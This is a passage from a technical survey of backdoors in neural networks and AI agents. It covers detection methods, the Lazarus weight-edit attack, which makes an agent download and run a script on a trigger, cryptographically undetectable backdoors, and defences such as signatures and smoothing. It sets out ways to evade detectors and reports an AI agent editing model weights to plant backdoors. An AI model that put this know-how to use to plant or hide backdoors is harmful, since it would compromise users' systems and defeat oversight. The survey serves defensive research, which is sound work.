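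Some checks for simple backdoors need much less computation. *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (Fields, Samragh and colleagues, 2021) examines only the last layer of a classifier. This layer has a row of weights for each class, and it calculates the class's score by multiplying these weights by the outputs of the previous layer and adding up the results. A trigger has to raise the score of the attacker's class on images from other classes. Ordinary training on poisoned data does this partly by making the weights in that class's row larger, so the row stands out from the others. With 43 classes and 512 inputs to the last layer, there are 22,016 weights to compare, which takes a laptop less than a second. The client needs no data and never runs the network. However, a trainer who knows about the check could prevent the row from standing out by penalising large differences between rows.

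| Method | What the defender pays for | Data | Triggers it is suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | One search per class for each network | Clean labelled images | Small, effective on images of every class, few infected classes |
| Scalable Trojan Scanner | One search for each network | Clean images without labels | Small, sending every image to a single class |
| MNTD | Hundreds of training runs in advance, then little per network | Enough to train shadow networks | Similar to those in the shadow networks |
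| STRIP | N extra runs for every input | Some clean images | Any size, effective whatever else the image shows |
| Trojan Signatures | One pass over the last layer's weights | None | Any, if training has left a mark in the last layer |

All the methods in the table except Trojan Signatures depend in some way on how the trigger behaves. The two patch searches and STRIP assume that the same trigger works on many different images. Nguyen and Tran's attack violates this assumption by giving each image its own trigger.

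### BadBone and six published defences

Yang and colleagues tested their attack, BadBone, against six defences. They targeted general-purpose image networks. A client downloads such a network and adapts it, without changing its weights, by learning a border of pixels to put around every image. The backdoor is active only when an image has both the client's border and the attacker's trigger. On the adapted networks, the trigger typically succeeded 97 to 99 per cent of the time.

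Three of the defences were detectors, and Yang and colleagues ran them on six backdoored networks. Neural Cleanse flagged none of the six, giving them anomaly indices between 1.03 and 1.45. ABS, which stimulates individual neurons and then tries to reconstruct a trigger, also flagged none. MNTD did better on one of the three network designs, where at least 98 per cent of its classifiers labelled the networks as backdoored, but for the other two designs the share was between 2 and 40 per cent.

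The other three defences, NAD, CLP and D-BR, try to remove a backdoor. NAD left the trigger working 99 per cent of the time on one network. Yang and colleagues tried CLP and D-BR on a single network. CLP disabled the backdoor but reduced accuracy on the client's task from 78 to 52 per cent. D-BR failed to remove the backdoor and reduced accuracy to 14 per cent.

Yang and colleagues attribute the failures to the backdoor staying dormant unless the border and the trigger appear together. This can't fully explain why the detectors failed, because the researchers ran them on the adapted networks, which already included the border. Neural Cleanse only had to find the trigger, a white square that covers about 0.2 per cent of the image, and it is still unclear why it didn't.

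The attack took about 11.5 hours on one Nvidia A100 processor for the smallest network. It also reduced one network's accuracy on its original task from 76 to 72 per cent, which a client might have noticed by comparing the network with the official version. The attacker must also have a good idea of what the client will use the network for. Help Net Security reported in *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* that researchers had no record of the attack in deployed systems.

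### TrojAI's blind tests

Researchers who publish a detector usually choose the networks they test it on. In TrojAI, teams submitted their detectors as software packages, and independent evaluators ran them on networks the teams had not seen, some with unfamiliar kinds of trigger.

Trigger inversion, the family of methods that includes Neural Cleanse, had its clearest lead in the later rounds, when the networks were larger. But Reese and colleagues found that detectors easily overfit to the networks used to develop them. Many still worked well when the architecture or dataset changed, but were extremely sensitive to the learning rate, the number of training passes and the characteristics of the trigger. A dishonest provider chooses all of these, and the client may never learn what they were. Adapting a detector from images to text also took the teams a lot of extra work.

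The evaluators also tested the detectors on backdoors that work only some of the time. They measured each detector by the probability that it ranks a random backdoored network as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. On networks that answer questions about a text, the median score was less than 0.05 lower with unreliable triggers than with reliable ones. On large language models, four detectors had a perfect score when the triggers worked more than 95 per cent of the time. With less reliable triggers, the scores varied widely and in the worst case fell to about the level of guessing. There were only 12 such models, so the exact scores mean little, but an attacker who can try a trigger many times may accept a less reliable one for a better chance of passing inspection.

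Trigger inversion also lets the client look at the reconstructed trigger. In a 2024 competition, a TrojAI team reconstructed triggers from an image network with 16 backdoors and used an image generator to make the results clearer. A hundred people then tried to identify each trigger from a list of eight options. While 92 per cent identified a picture of a clownfish pasted onto the image, only 5 per cent identified a change of texture over the whole image, such as elephant skin or wood grain, which is worse than guessing. Most of the other competitors also did badly on textures.

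Combining detectors from different teams gave better results than combining several from one team, although the advantage didn't always hold on new test data. The client also has to run every detector in the combination. The teams adapted most of their methods to work with few or no reference networks, which is the situation of a client who has received a single model. One of the most successful approaches trains several "student" networks to imitate the suspect network and looks for statistical differences between them and the original. This removes the need for a reference collection, but the client has to train networks again. Reese and colleagues consider detection with so little data very difficult in theory, especially for cryptographic backdoors. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some of these are undetectable by any efficient test.

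TrojAI did not test its detectors on speech models, models built for step-by-step reasoning, or AI agents. It also left out the largest language models, by which Reese and colleagues mean those with more than about seven billion parameters.

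## Lazarus and earlier direct edits to stored weights

An intruder who gains write access to a finished model's file can plant a backdoor without any training, by changing a small fraction of the weights. Gu and colleagues multiplied certain weights to strengthen their traffic-sign backdoor, but they had planted it by training. Later attacks needed less and less training. In November 2026, Zeng, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft showed in *Lazare, veni foras* that an intruder can take control of an AI agent by editing fewer than ten neurons.

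### From partial retraining to editing by hand

The Trojaning attack that Liu, Ma and colleagues published in 2018 starts from a network that someone else has trained, but it still requires retraining part of that network. The attacker works out a trigger that strongly excites chosen neurons, then trains that part of the network to respond to the trigger.

*Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2022) showed how to add a backdoor by editing a network's weights directly. The attacker finds neurons that an image network can lose without becoming less accurate, and changes their weights so that they carry a signal from the trigger to the attacker's label. This requires 50 to 250 sample images, which need not come from the original training set. The edit took a few minutes on small networks and an hour on a large face-recognition network. The trigger worked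 at least 96 per cent of the time, and clean accuracy fell by about 3 percentage points at most.

An attacker who sets weights directly can also plan for particular defences. Hong and colleagues used a larger trigger on a digit-recognition network to evade Neural Cleanse, which cut the detection rate to 10 per cent while the trigger still worked more than 98 per cent of the time. Neural Cleanse never flagged the network when they used a smaller trigger, which worked 93 per cent of the time. Fine-tuning on clean data lowered the success rate by only about 11 percentage points, because training hardly changes the weights around a neuron that is inactive on clean inputs. The success rate was still at least 81 per cent after fine-pruning, although on one of the two datasets tested, fine-pruning weakened the handcrafted backdoors more than those inserted by poisoning the training data.

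Hong and colleagues concluded that no defence can stop every handcrafted backdoor, just as no tool can find every piece of malicious code in a compiled program. They argued by analogy, but Goldwasser and colleagues have proved a version of the claim for specially constructed weights. Hong and colleagues also believe that for any single backdoored network, some defence would detect the backdoor. If so, the advantage goes to whoever moves second, such as an intruder who already knows which scanner the client uses.

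Direct edits to language models followed soon afterwards. Zeng and colleagues describe a 2023 public demonstration by Mithril Security. The company used a technique for changing single facts to make the open model GPT-J-6B repeat a chosen falsehood, then uploaded the altered model to Hugging Face. The model still performed normally on standard benchmarks.

### What Lazarus does to an agent

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that carries out the commands the model writes. TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes a demonstration by Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Microsoft researchers. He changed ten neurons in Nemotron-Terminal-8B, an Nvidia model with 8 billion parameters, and told an agent using the model to repair a web server program. The agent worked normally for three turns. Then the server returned a "connection refused"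 error, which triggered the backdoor, and the model wrote a command to download and run an external script.

A short command is enough because the script can be any length, and it runs with the permissions the user has given the agent. The trigger can also be a date, so that the model behaves well through months of testing.

Language models write one token at a time. In the last layer of the 8-billion-parameter model, more than 12,000 neurons each contribute to the scores of the candidate tokens. A neuron's contribution is a(h) · w, where h is the model's internal summary of the text so far, a(h) is how strongly the neuron responds to it, and w determines which tokens' scores rise or fall. Some neurons contribute almost nothing on ordinary text. Lazarus rewrites a few of these dormant neurons so that a(h) stays near zero until the trigger appears, when w strongly favours one token. Each edited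 neuron supplies one token, and several in succession spell out the command.

The neurons don't have to learn to recognise the trigger from scratch, because the model's internal summary already contains information about whether it is present. Zeng and colleagues found that a linear classifier using this summary could tell triggered from ordinary contexts with over 96 per cent accuracy in all three models they tested.

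They also proved a limit on the side effects. Let κ be the average change in the model's next-token probabilities from silencing the chosen neurons, measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If the trigger is sufficiently distinct from ordinary text, an intruder can plant the command while shifting those probabilities by at most √(κ/2) + ε on average, where ε can be as small as the intruder wants. The bound applies only to the ordinary inputs included in the analysis. In two of the models, κ stayed below 0.001 even with 128 neurons silenced, so the first term was at most about 0.022. Benchmarks are unlikely to reveal a change that small.

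### How reliable the edit is, and what it costs

In the main experiments on the Nvidia model, Zeng and colleagues edited seven neurons using 23 recorded examples of the agent at work. The model predicted the full command in at least 98.8 per cent of triggered test cases. The larger Qwen3.6-27B was harder to attack. With one kind of trigger, the attack succeeded 51 per cent of the time using 23 examples and 84 per cent using about 2,400.

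These figures come from recorded conversations. When the Nvidia model wrote freely, the trigger still worked about 99 per cent of the time. In one of the two set-ups, however, the command also appeared in 0.14 per cent of runs without the trigger (about 3 in 2,169). The backdoored Qwen model completed 37 of 88 terminal tasks, compared with 41 for the original. Each model had only one attempt per task, so the difference could be due to chance. A client would also need the original's score to notice it.

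The intruder also has to know something about the client's software, which recognises a command only if the model writes it in the right format. Zeng and colleagues used a single edit of Qwen for several agent programs, and the model produced the exact text in 26 to 75 per cent of cases, depending on the program. For the program with the lowest rate, 88 of the 96 failures had the right command but a mistake in the surrounding format.

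The attacker mainly needs access to the model's file. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system could provide it, so models that a company builds for itself are exposed too. The attack takes little computation. The attacker must run the model to collect examples and may then refine the edited neurons with a few hundred training steps, keeping all other weights fixed.

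Zeng and colleagues don't estimate what this costs, but Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) report the cost of a related attack in *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*. They gave DeepSeek Flash, a general language model, a description of a backdoor and let it edit the weights of three open models with at most about 3 billion parameters. The 18 runs cost an average of $1.74 each. That is the cost per attempt, successful or not, and the models were small, but the result suggests that expertise may not be much of a barrier. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, discovered the core idea of Lazarus in February 2026.

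Microsoft has not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack.

### Comparison with the original weights

A client who has a trustworthy copy of the original model can compare the two files. At two bytes per weight, an 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 gigabytes, so a computer that reads one gigabyte per second can read both files in about half a minute. The client doesn't need a graphics processor, test inputs or knowledge of the trigger. If the files should be identical, any difference shows that something has changed, but not whether the change is malicious.

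Many clients download a fine-tuned version of a well-known model, or a quantised version, whose weights have been rounded to take up less space. Almost every weight may then differ from the original for a legitimate reason, so the client has to look at how the differences are distributed instead of checking that the files are identical.

In ordinary fine-tuning, each example slightly adjusts a great many weights, because many of them had some influence on the answer. Thousands of examples push the weights in different directions, so the overall change is usually small and spread through the model. Lazarus changes only three lists of weights for each edited neuron, or 21 lists for a seven-neuron edit. Those changes have to be large because each neuron must outweigh everything else in the network that pushes the output toward a different token. A client who measured how much each neuron in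 the last layer had changed should therefore see a few that changed far more than the rest.

Help Net Security reports that Microsoft recommends this comparison before deployment and after every update. It is well suited to Lazarus as published, but Zeng and colleagues measured their detection rates without the original, so those rates don't show how often the comparison would succeed on fine-tuned models. An intruder might also try to spread the change over more neurons.

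A client whose provider trained the network from scratch has no clean original to compare it with. The comparison also fails if the publisher doesn't reveal which base model it used, or if the intruder has altered the copy that everyone treats as the original.

### Reading a trigger from the difference

A backdoor planted by fine-tuning can spread beyond a few neurons, but comparing the model's weights with the base model's can still reveal it. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, fine-tuned small language models to agree with a user's wrong answer whenever the prompt began with a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:". The detection method subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and calculates how strongly the difference in the early layers acts on each token in the vocabulary.

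This score alone is weak evidence of a backdoor, because two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same base model rank the tokens in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore also calculates the score for several clean fine-tunes and measures how many standard deviations each token's score in the suspect model lies above their average. In the example, "ledger" ranked first out of 49,152 tokens. On two families of models, the method ranked part of the trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors.

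The client needs the base model and about five clean fine-tunes, but never has to run the suspect model. However, an attacker who knows the method can train the model to keep the score low. In Khilar's tests, this hid the trigger completely, the backdoor worked every time, and clean accuracy didn't change. Finding the trigger also doesn't show the client which weights to repair. When Khilar restored all the examined weights to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97 per cent of the time.

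The experiments used an artificial task and models of roughly a billion parameters or fewer, and larger models may be harder to read. Khilar cites another weight-based detector, which checks small add-on files that modify a language model. On a scale where 1.00 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing, its score fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on those with 7 billion.

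### AI agents as auditors

Microsoft also suggested that advanced AI agents could inspect models for suspicious weights. Kevin Kirkwood, chief information security officer at the security company Exabeam, objected in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* that Microsoft had given no detection rates, false-positive rates or costs. He was responding to a blog post, and Zeng and colleagues' paper does report both rates, but not the cost of an audit.

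Zeng and colleagues collected 114 models edited with Lazarus and 103 unedited ones. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each examined every model separately for up to two hours. They could read the weights and run the model, but had no original to compare it with. Zeng and colleagues also built a statistical detector, partly by studying how an AI agent had identified edited models. The detector looks for neurons with unusual weights in the last layer. The researchers fitted it to some of the models and tested it on the other 66.

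| Auditor | Edited models flagged | Edited models called clean | Clean models flagged | Clean models called clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 83 of 114 | 0 | 1 of 103 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64 of 114 | 47 | 2 of 103 | 96 |
| Statistical detector | 32 of 35 | 3 | 3 of 31 | 28 |

In the remaining cases, the AI auditors reached no verdict. Astra's warnings were nearly always right, but it cleared none of the clean models. Opus cleared most of the clean models but also 47 of the edited ones. A client therefore can't rely on either to confirm that a model is safe.

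False alarms matter more when backdoors are rare. Suppose a repository scans 10,000 models, of which 10 have been edited. At the rates in the table, the statistical detector would catch about nine of them and flag about 970 clean models. Someone would have to investigate every warning, and only about one in a hundred would be correct. Astra would raise fewer false alarms if its rate stayed the same at this scale, but that rate is estimated from a single false alarm, and auditing every model could take up to 20,000 hours of agent time.

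Kirkwood also argued that catching experimental edits doesn't show that a scanner would catch an attacker who designs around it. The paper doesn't answer this objection. All the edited models were variants of the same three originals, edited with the same attack, and the statistical detector was tested on models very similar to those it was fitted to. Zeng and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, an edited neuron must have weights above a minimum size if the intruder uses one neuron per token. If the intruder spreads the same effect over N neurons, the guaranteed minimum for the most conspicuous one shrinks in proportion to 1/N. This weakens the guarantee against an intruder who can edit more neurons, though it doesn't prove that detection would get worse.

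### Hashes and signatures

A client who hasn't kept the original file can still compare the current file with the original's cryptographic fingerprint. The hash function that produces the fingerprint gives a completely different result if one bit changes, and there is no known practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint. Checking a 16-gigabyte model means reading it once, which takes about 16 seconds at one gigabyte per second. The check would reveal an intruder's change even if it added a backdoor that no efficient examination of the weights could find.

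The client needs a fingerprint from a source the intruder can't alter, unlike the wiki that listed the Caffe Model Zoo's models. If the publisher adds a digital signature, made with a secret key, the client can get the fingerprint from any source. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and an intruder without the secret key can't produce a valid signature for an edited file.

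Even an honest publisher may sign a compromised model, because an insider could have edited the weights beforehand or the base model could already have been compromised. Zeng and colleagues therefore regard signatures as evidence of a model's origin, not of its safety.

Every legitimate update also creates a new file and requires a new signature. Zeng and colleagues recommend a signed record of the base model, its earlier versions and each round of fine-tuning. If the earlier versions are still available, a client can compare each one with the next and see where an unexpected change first appeared. The publisher has to keep the old files and protect its keys, and the client has to trust whoever signed the first version.

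Clients can also limit the damage if a backdoor gets through. Help Net Security lists Microsoft's advice to give agents only the permissions they need, run their code in an isolated environment, restrict outgoing network traffic and require a person to approve risky commands. In the Lazarus demonstration, blocking the download would have stopped the script even with the backdoor in place. Requiring approval takes staff time for as long as the agent is in use, and removes some of the benefit of an agent that can work unattended.

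## Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

Researchers have built detectors that look for the traces known attacks leave, and then built attacks that leave fewer traces. A client can't tell from this history whether a better detector would solve the problem. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, if their cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient test can detect the backdoors they construct, including tests that nobody has invented yet.

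In their example of the bank and its loan classifier, they call the dishonest provider Snoogle. The bank knows that an accuracy test would miss the small changes that Snoogle sells to applicants, so it wants to check whether such changes can flip the classifier's decisions. The question is whether that check, or any other, can detect a backdoor.

### Indistinguishable from an honest network

Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor as a pair of algorithms. One replaces honest training and returns a network together with a secret backdoor key. The other uses the key to change any input slightly so that the network gives a different answer.

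To define "undetectable", they imagine giving a test either a network from the honest training algorithm or one from the backdoored algorithm. The test's advantage is

| Pr(alarm on a backdoored network) − Pr(alarm on an honest network) |

A test's advantage is the difference between the share of backdoored networks it flags and the share of honest networks it flags. A test that flags 70 per cent of each has an advantage of zero, so its alarms don't help the client tell them apart. A backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test has a negligible advantage, meaning one that shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other fixed power of 1/n as the provider increases n, a security parameter such as the length of the key. The black-box version of this definition covers tests that can only query the network, while the white-box version covers tests that can also read its weights and are given the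 training data.

Measuring accuracy is an efficient test, so an undetectable backdoor can't noticeably reduce accuracy on clean inputs. For the same reason, the bank's plan to test for small changes fails. Suppose the honest algorithm always produced networks whose answers no small change to the input could flip. In the backdoored networks, every input would have some small change that flips its answer, but any efficient test that passed the honest networks would pass the backdoored ones almost as often.

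### A signature as the trigger

Goldwasser and colleagues' first construction adds a backdoor to any classifier, and they introduce it with a simple checksum. The provider divides the numbers in the input into n groups and chooses a secret bit for each group. The backdoor activates if the count of non-negative numbers in every group is odd or even as that group's secret bit requires. An input matches by chance with probability 1/2ⁿ, but the provider can make any input match by flipping the sign of at most one number per group. However, anyone who reads the network or collects enough altered inputs can work out the secret bits.

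A digital signature, like those that publishers attach to model files, removes this weakness. The provider keeps the secret key, puts the public key into the network and treats each input as three parts (m, y, z). The message m is most of the application, y is a single bit, and z is a string of n bits long enough to hold a signature. If h is the original classifier, with +1 for approval and −1 for refusal, the backdoored classifier returns

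(−1)^y if z is a valid signature of (m, y), and h(m, y, z) otherwise.

To get a loan approved, Snoogle leaves m unchanged, sets y to 0, signs the pair (m, y) with its secret key and writes the signature into z. This changes at most n + 1 bits of the application.

The two classifiers differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature. To find such an input, the bank would have to forge a signature, which is infeasible without the secret key. Reading the network doesn't help, because it contains only the public key. Trigger inversion therefore fails, as does any other efficient method that depends on triggering the backdoor. The proof requires only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on them.

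The construction is also non-replicable. Someone who has seen many altered applications, even ones made to order, is no better at producing a new one than someone who has seen none. By contrast, anyone who sees a photograph of a BadNets trigger sticker can use that backdoor. Snoogle's customers therefore can't make new altered applications to sell, and a bank that obtains some can't make more to study.

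Someone reading the code would see a signature check running beside the original network, which Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide. They show that some lattice-based signature schemes allow a check only four layers deep, so it wouldn't add depth to a deeper network, but they don't prove that a reader would miss it. A client who fixed the architecture, as in BadNets, should notice the additional parts. The construction is better suited to a provider that hosts the model and lets the client see only its answers.

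The signature also has to fit into the input. A common type of signature is 512 bits long. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, so the signature fits easily in their lowest bits. A loan application with a name, an address and a few amounts has much less room, so an image classifier would be an easier target than the bank's loan classifier.

### Random features with a hidden direction

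The second construction survives a full reading of the network, but it applies to a particular way of training. Random Fourier features, a method that Rahimi and Recht published in 2007, produces a network with one hidden layer:

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)) )

Each gᵢ is a list of random numbers drawn from a bell curve, one for each entry of the input x, and each bᵢ is a random number between 0 and 1. The product ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. The trainer draws gᵢ and bᵢ once, and training adjusts only the weights wᵢ.

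The dishonest provider follows this procedure exactly, except when it draws the gᵢ. It first picks a secret key, a list of numbers as long as the input. It then draws each gᵢ so that ⟨gᵢ, key⟩ is almost exactly halfway between two whole numbers, such as 2.5 or −0.5. To activate the backdoor, it adds the key to the input:

cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x + key⟩ + bᵢ)) = cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ) + 2π⟨gᵢ, key⟩) ≈ −cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ))

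The last step works because 2π times 2.5 is 5π, and adding an odd multiple of π to an angle reverses the sign of its cosine. If ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ is 0.1, for example, the cosine changes from 0.81 to −0.81. Every term changes sign, so the sum does too, and the network gives the opposite answer. The proof assumes that the original sum isn't too close to zero, since the small rounding errors could otherwise determine the sign of the new sum.

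If the bank plots the gᵢ as points in space, honestly generated ones form a smooth round cloud. The provider's points look the same from almost every angle, but viewed along the direction of the key they lie in thin, evenly spaced layers. Researchers call this distribution "Gaussian pancakes". The cloud's spread is practically the same in all directions, so standard methods that look for a direction with unusual variance don't find the layers, and the bank would have to guess the right direction.

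Goldwasser and colleagues connect this search to lattice problems in cryptography. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, made by adding whole-number multiples of a set of starting vectors. Finding a very short vector in a lattice appears to be hard even for quantum computers, and much of the cryptography designed to resist them depends on this difficulty. Bruna, Regev and colleagues had proved that an efficient way to recognise the pancakes would give an efficient quantum algorithm for lattice problems. The rest of the training is identical in both cases, so a test for the backdoored network could also be used to recognise the pancakes.

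The key can leave most of the input unchanged. If the input has 10,000 entries, the provider could choose a key that changes only 100, or even 10. Changing fewer entries makes the key less conspicuous, but it probably also makes the hidden direction easier to find in practice, because the search covers fewer entries.

This backdoor is highly replicable, unlike the signature version. Anyone who has an altered input and its original can subtract one from the other to get the key, which works on every other input. If the bank persuades one Snoogle customer to hand over both versions of an application, it can prove the backdoor exists and recognise when it is used.

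### An implementation in ordinary Python

The 2022 paper contained no experiments. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues built the second construction with standard numerical software in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026). Their main test used inputs with 64 entries, a key that changed 10 of them, and 1,200 random features. The backdoored network was 68.8 per cent accurate on clean inputs, compared with 68.4 per cent for an honest one.

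The key flipped 86.9 per cent of answers, although under the theorem it should flip them all. Collins and colleagues traced the shortfall to a setting that allowed ⟨gᵢ, key⟩ to be up to 0.1 away from the halfway point. When they reduced that limit to 0.001, the key flipped more than 99 per cent of answers. None of six statistical tests, three on the weights and three on the network's behaviour, distinguished the backdoored network from a clean one.

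The experiment shows that the attack takes little skill or computation. One of the two programs that Collins and colleagues wrote for drawing the numbers discards about four in five attempts, and the other discards none. The experiment is weaker evidence that detection is hard. They point out that the lattice results apply as the dimensions grow, and that nothing shows the problem to be hard at the sizes they tested, up to 128 entries. A determined auditor would also choose inputs based on earlier answers, which was not done in any of the six tests.

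The backdoor is less impressive in practice because adding a randomly drawn wrong key also flipped 48.9 per cent of answers. Collins and colleagues read this as proof that the backdoor responds only to the right key, but it also suggests that the network's answers were already unstable under changes of this kind, and that the real key reliably causes a flip that other changes cause only some of the time. A client who tested the network's stability would have had a reason to reject it, though the honest network would presumably have failed the same test.

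The provider also risks detection each time it uses the key. Collins and colleagues note that a client who keeps input logs might find the same change recurring in otherwise unrelated inputs. The proof covers inspection of the network but not of these logs.

### Honest training on dishonest random numbers

The bank could require Snoogle to prove that it ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data. Such cryptographic proofs exist, although producing one takes considerably more computation than the training. But Snoogle could run the agreed algorithm, supply a valid proof, and still plant a backdoor by tampering with the random numbers the algorithm uses. Even if Snoogle shows the bank those numbers, the bank can't distinguish them from numbers drawn honestly.

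The proof therefore has to cover the source of the randomness. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client could supply the random numbers, the provider could prove it drew them correctly, or several servers could generate them together, which is safe if at least one server is honest. For random Fourier features, the first option should take little computation. The bank can send a short seed from which both sides calculate the gᵢ, and since training never changes them, it can compare its own list with the one in the finished network. In most other networks, training overwrites the initial random numbers, so the bank would need the full proof.

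All of this assumes that the client knows which algorithm the provider should run. Many clients also pay for the provider's expertise and let it choose the algorithm. Goldwasser and colleagues consider this case much harder and leave it as an open problem.

### Three copies and a majority vote

A client that can't detect a backdoor may also be unable to damage it by training the network further on its own data. Gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, moves a weight only if a tiny change in that weight would affect the loss. If no single weight has any effect, the algorithm leaves them all unchanged.

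Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a provider can convert any network into one that gives the same answers on every input but that gradient descent cannot change, whatever loss function the client chooses. The provider places three copies of the network side by side and adds a final unit that outputs the majority answer. A small change to one weight can alter the answer of only one copy, and the other two outvote it. The final unit also tolerates a change in any of its own weights. The new network is one layer deeper and about three times as large, so running it takes about three times as much computation.

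The proof relies on outputs that are exactly 0 or 1, but in practice networks usually produce graded scores during training. It also covers only gradient descent. A client that changed many weights at once, for example by adding noise, could affect two copies together. If a provider protected the whole network in this way, a client would probably notice, because the network would learn nothing when the client tried to adapt it to a new task.

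The signature backdoor usually persists without the extra copies. The client can't produce a valid signature, so the signature check outputs "no" for every training example. If the check ends in a unit that outputs zero for "no" and doesn't react to small changes in its input, the gradients inside the check are zero. Training then updates the rest of the network as usual and leaves the backdoor intact. Goldwasser and colleagues pose as an open problem whether a backdoor that is undetectable to a white-box test can also be made to persist.

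### Noise as a defence

A client that can neither find the backdoor nor train it away can change how it uses the network. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse smoothing, in which the client adds random noise to the input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and averages the answers. Changing one bit usually invalidates a signature that activates the backdoor, so the noise would break it. In the bank's case, randomising the last few digits of the requested amount would destroy any trigger hidden there and hardly affect the decision.

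The theorem applies to networks whose output lies between −1 and 1. If H is the smoothed network and σ is the scale of the noise, then for any inputs x and x′

|H(x) − H(x′)| ≤ (e√2 / σ) · ‖x − x′‖

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the inputs. The bound requires no assumptions about the network, so it holds even if the provider designed the network to resist smoothing. To stop a trigger of size r from moving the output by more than 0.25, the client needs noise with a scale of about 15 times r.

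Noise on that scale also blurs the differences between legitimate inputs. If the correct answer changes by at most L per unit of distance, and the inputs are evenly spread over some region, smoothing increases the average error by at most

2Lσ√d

where d is the number of entries in the input. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, keeping this limit below 0.1 at the noise level above would require the correct answer to change by no more than about 0.00006 over a distance equal to the trigger's size. Few real tasks are likely to meet that condition. The formula gives a worst case, however, and Goldwasser and colleagues cite experiments in which smoothed networks remained accurate. A client can simply measure the accuracy of the smoothed network on its own examples.

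Smoothing also multiplies the computation for each answer. The bound that Goldwasser and colleagues use implies about 740 runs of the network to estimate the average to within 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence, and about 74,000 to estimate it to within 0.01. The number of runs doesn't depend on the size of the network.

The client also needs an upper limit on the size of the trigger. A provider that knows how much noise the client adds can use a larger trigger, or add error-correcting codes so that the signature survives small disturbances. In the worst case, only noise strong enough to make the network useless would disable the backdoor. Even so, smoothing shows that a defender may be able to neutralise a backdoor without finding it, and later researchers have developed that idea.

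### Sparse principal component analysis

Random Fourier features differ greatly from the networks that clients usually download. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) tried to extend white-box undetectability to ordinary trained image classifiers. Their attack, Sparse Backdoor, relies on a different hard problem, which Goldwasser and colleagues had already used for a simple network with a single random layer.

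Principal component analysis finds the direction in which a set of points varies most. In the sparse version, this direction involves only a few of the coordinates. The detection problem starts with t points, each a list of d numbers. Either all the numbers are independent draws from a standard bell curve, or the points have some additional variance θ along a hidden direction v with only k non-zero entries. In symbols, each point comes from

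N(0, I) or N(0, I + θvvᵀ)

and the task is to say which. If θ is large, the points are visibly stretched in one direction. If it is small, random variation in the other directions hides the stretch unless the observer knows which k coordinates to look at. With 512 coordinates and a direction that uses 22, there are more than 10³⁸ possible choices.

Researchers believe that no efficient algorithm solves the problem when k is at most about √d and θ is small compared with k√(log d / t). They have linked it to the planted clique problem, the task of detecting a small group of people who all know one another in a large network of otherwise random acquaintances. Despite decades of work, no one has found an efficient method for groups smaller than the square root of the number of people.

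### A backdoor in a trained classifier

Proving that a backdoor is undetectable requires comparing the backdoored network with an honest one, so the proof needs a mathematical description of honest weights. For random features, honest weights follow a bell curve. Nobody has such a description for the weights of a trained network. Choudhary and colleagues therefore construct their own standard of comparison by adding a little random noise to some columns of the weight tables in a finished classifier's last layers. They prove that, under certain conditions, the noise barely changes the network's answers, and argue that a sound detector must therefore classify the noisy network as clean.

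The backdoored network has the same noise plus a hidden component. For a column of original weights w, the two versions are

reference: w + η
backdoored: w + η + ξv

where η is the noise, v is the secret sparse direction and ξ is a random number drawn separately for each column. A client that knew w could subtract it, but would then face exactly the sparse detection problem, with θ equal to the variance of ξ divided by the variance of each entry of η. An efficient test for the backdoor would therefore be an efficient solution to that problem.

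The attacker leaves the earlier layers, which turn an image into a list of features, unchanged. The attacker then computes a faint pattern that, when added to any image, shifts its features in the direction v. No pixel value changes by more than 24 on a scale of 0 to 255. The altered columns carry this shift through the last layers, and the attacker assigns the largest positive ξ in the final layer to the class it wants the network to choose. The attack needs sample images and some computation to find the pattern, but no retraining.

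Choudhary and colleagues tested nine combinations of network and dataset, running each ten times. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes, SVHN contains images of house numbers, and GTSRB contains images of traffic signs in 43 classes.

| Dataset | Network | Original clean accuracy (%) | Backdoored clean accuracy (%) | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ConvNet | 80.2 | 74.1 | 99.5 |
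| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 86.8 | 78.3 | 93.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer | 97.5 | 97.3 | 99.6 |
| SVHN | ConvNet | 91.1 | 85.2 | 75.5 |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 94.3 | 85.2 | 80.4 |
| SVHN | Vision transformer | 96.9 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| GTSRB | ConvNet | 88.7 | 80.8 | 75.0 |
| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 94.4 | 87.4 | 60.8 |
| GTSRB | Vision transformer | 98.0 | 97.6 | 70.8 |

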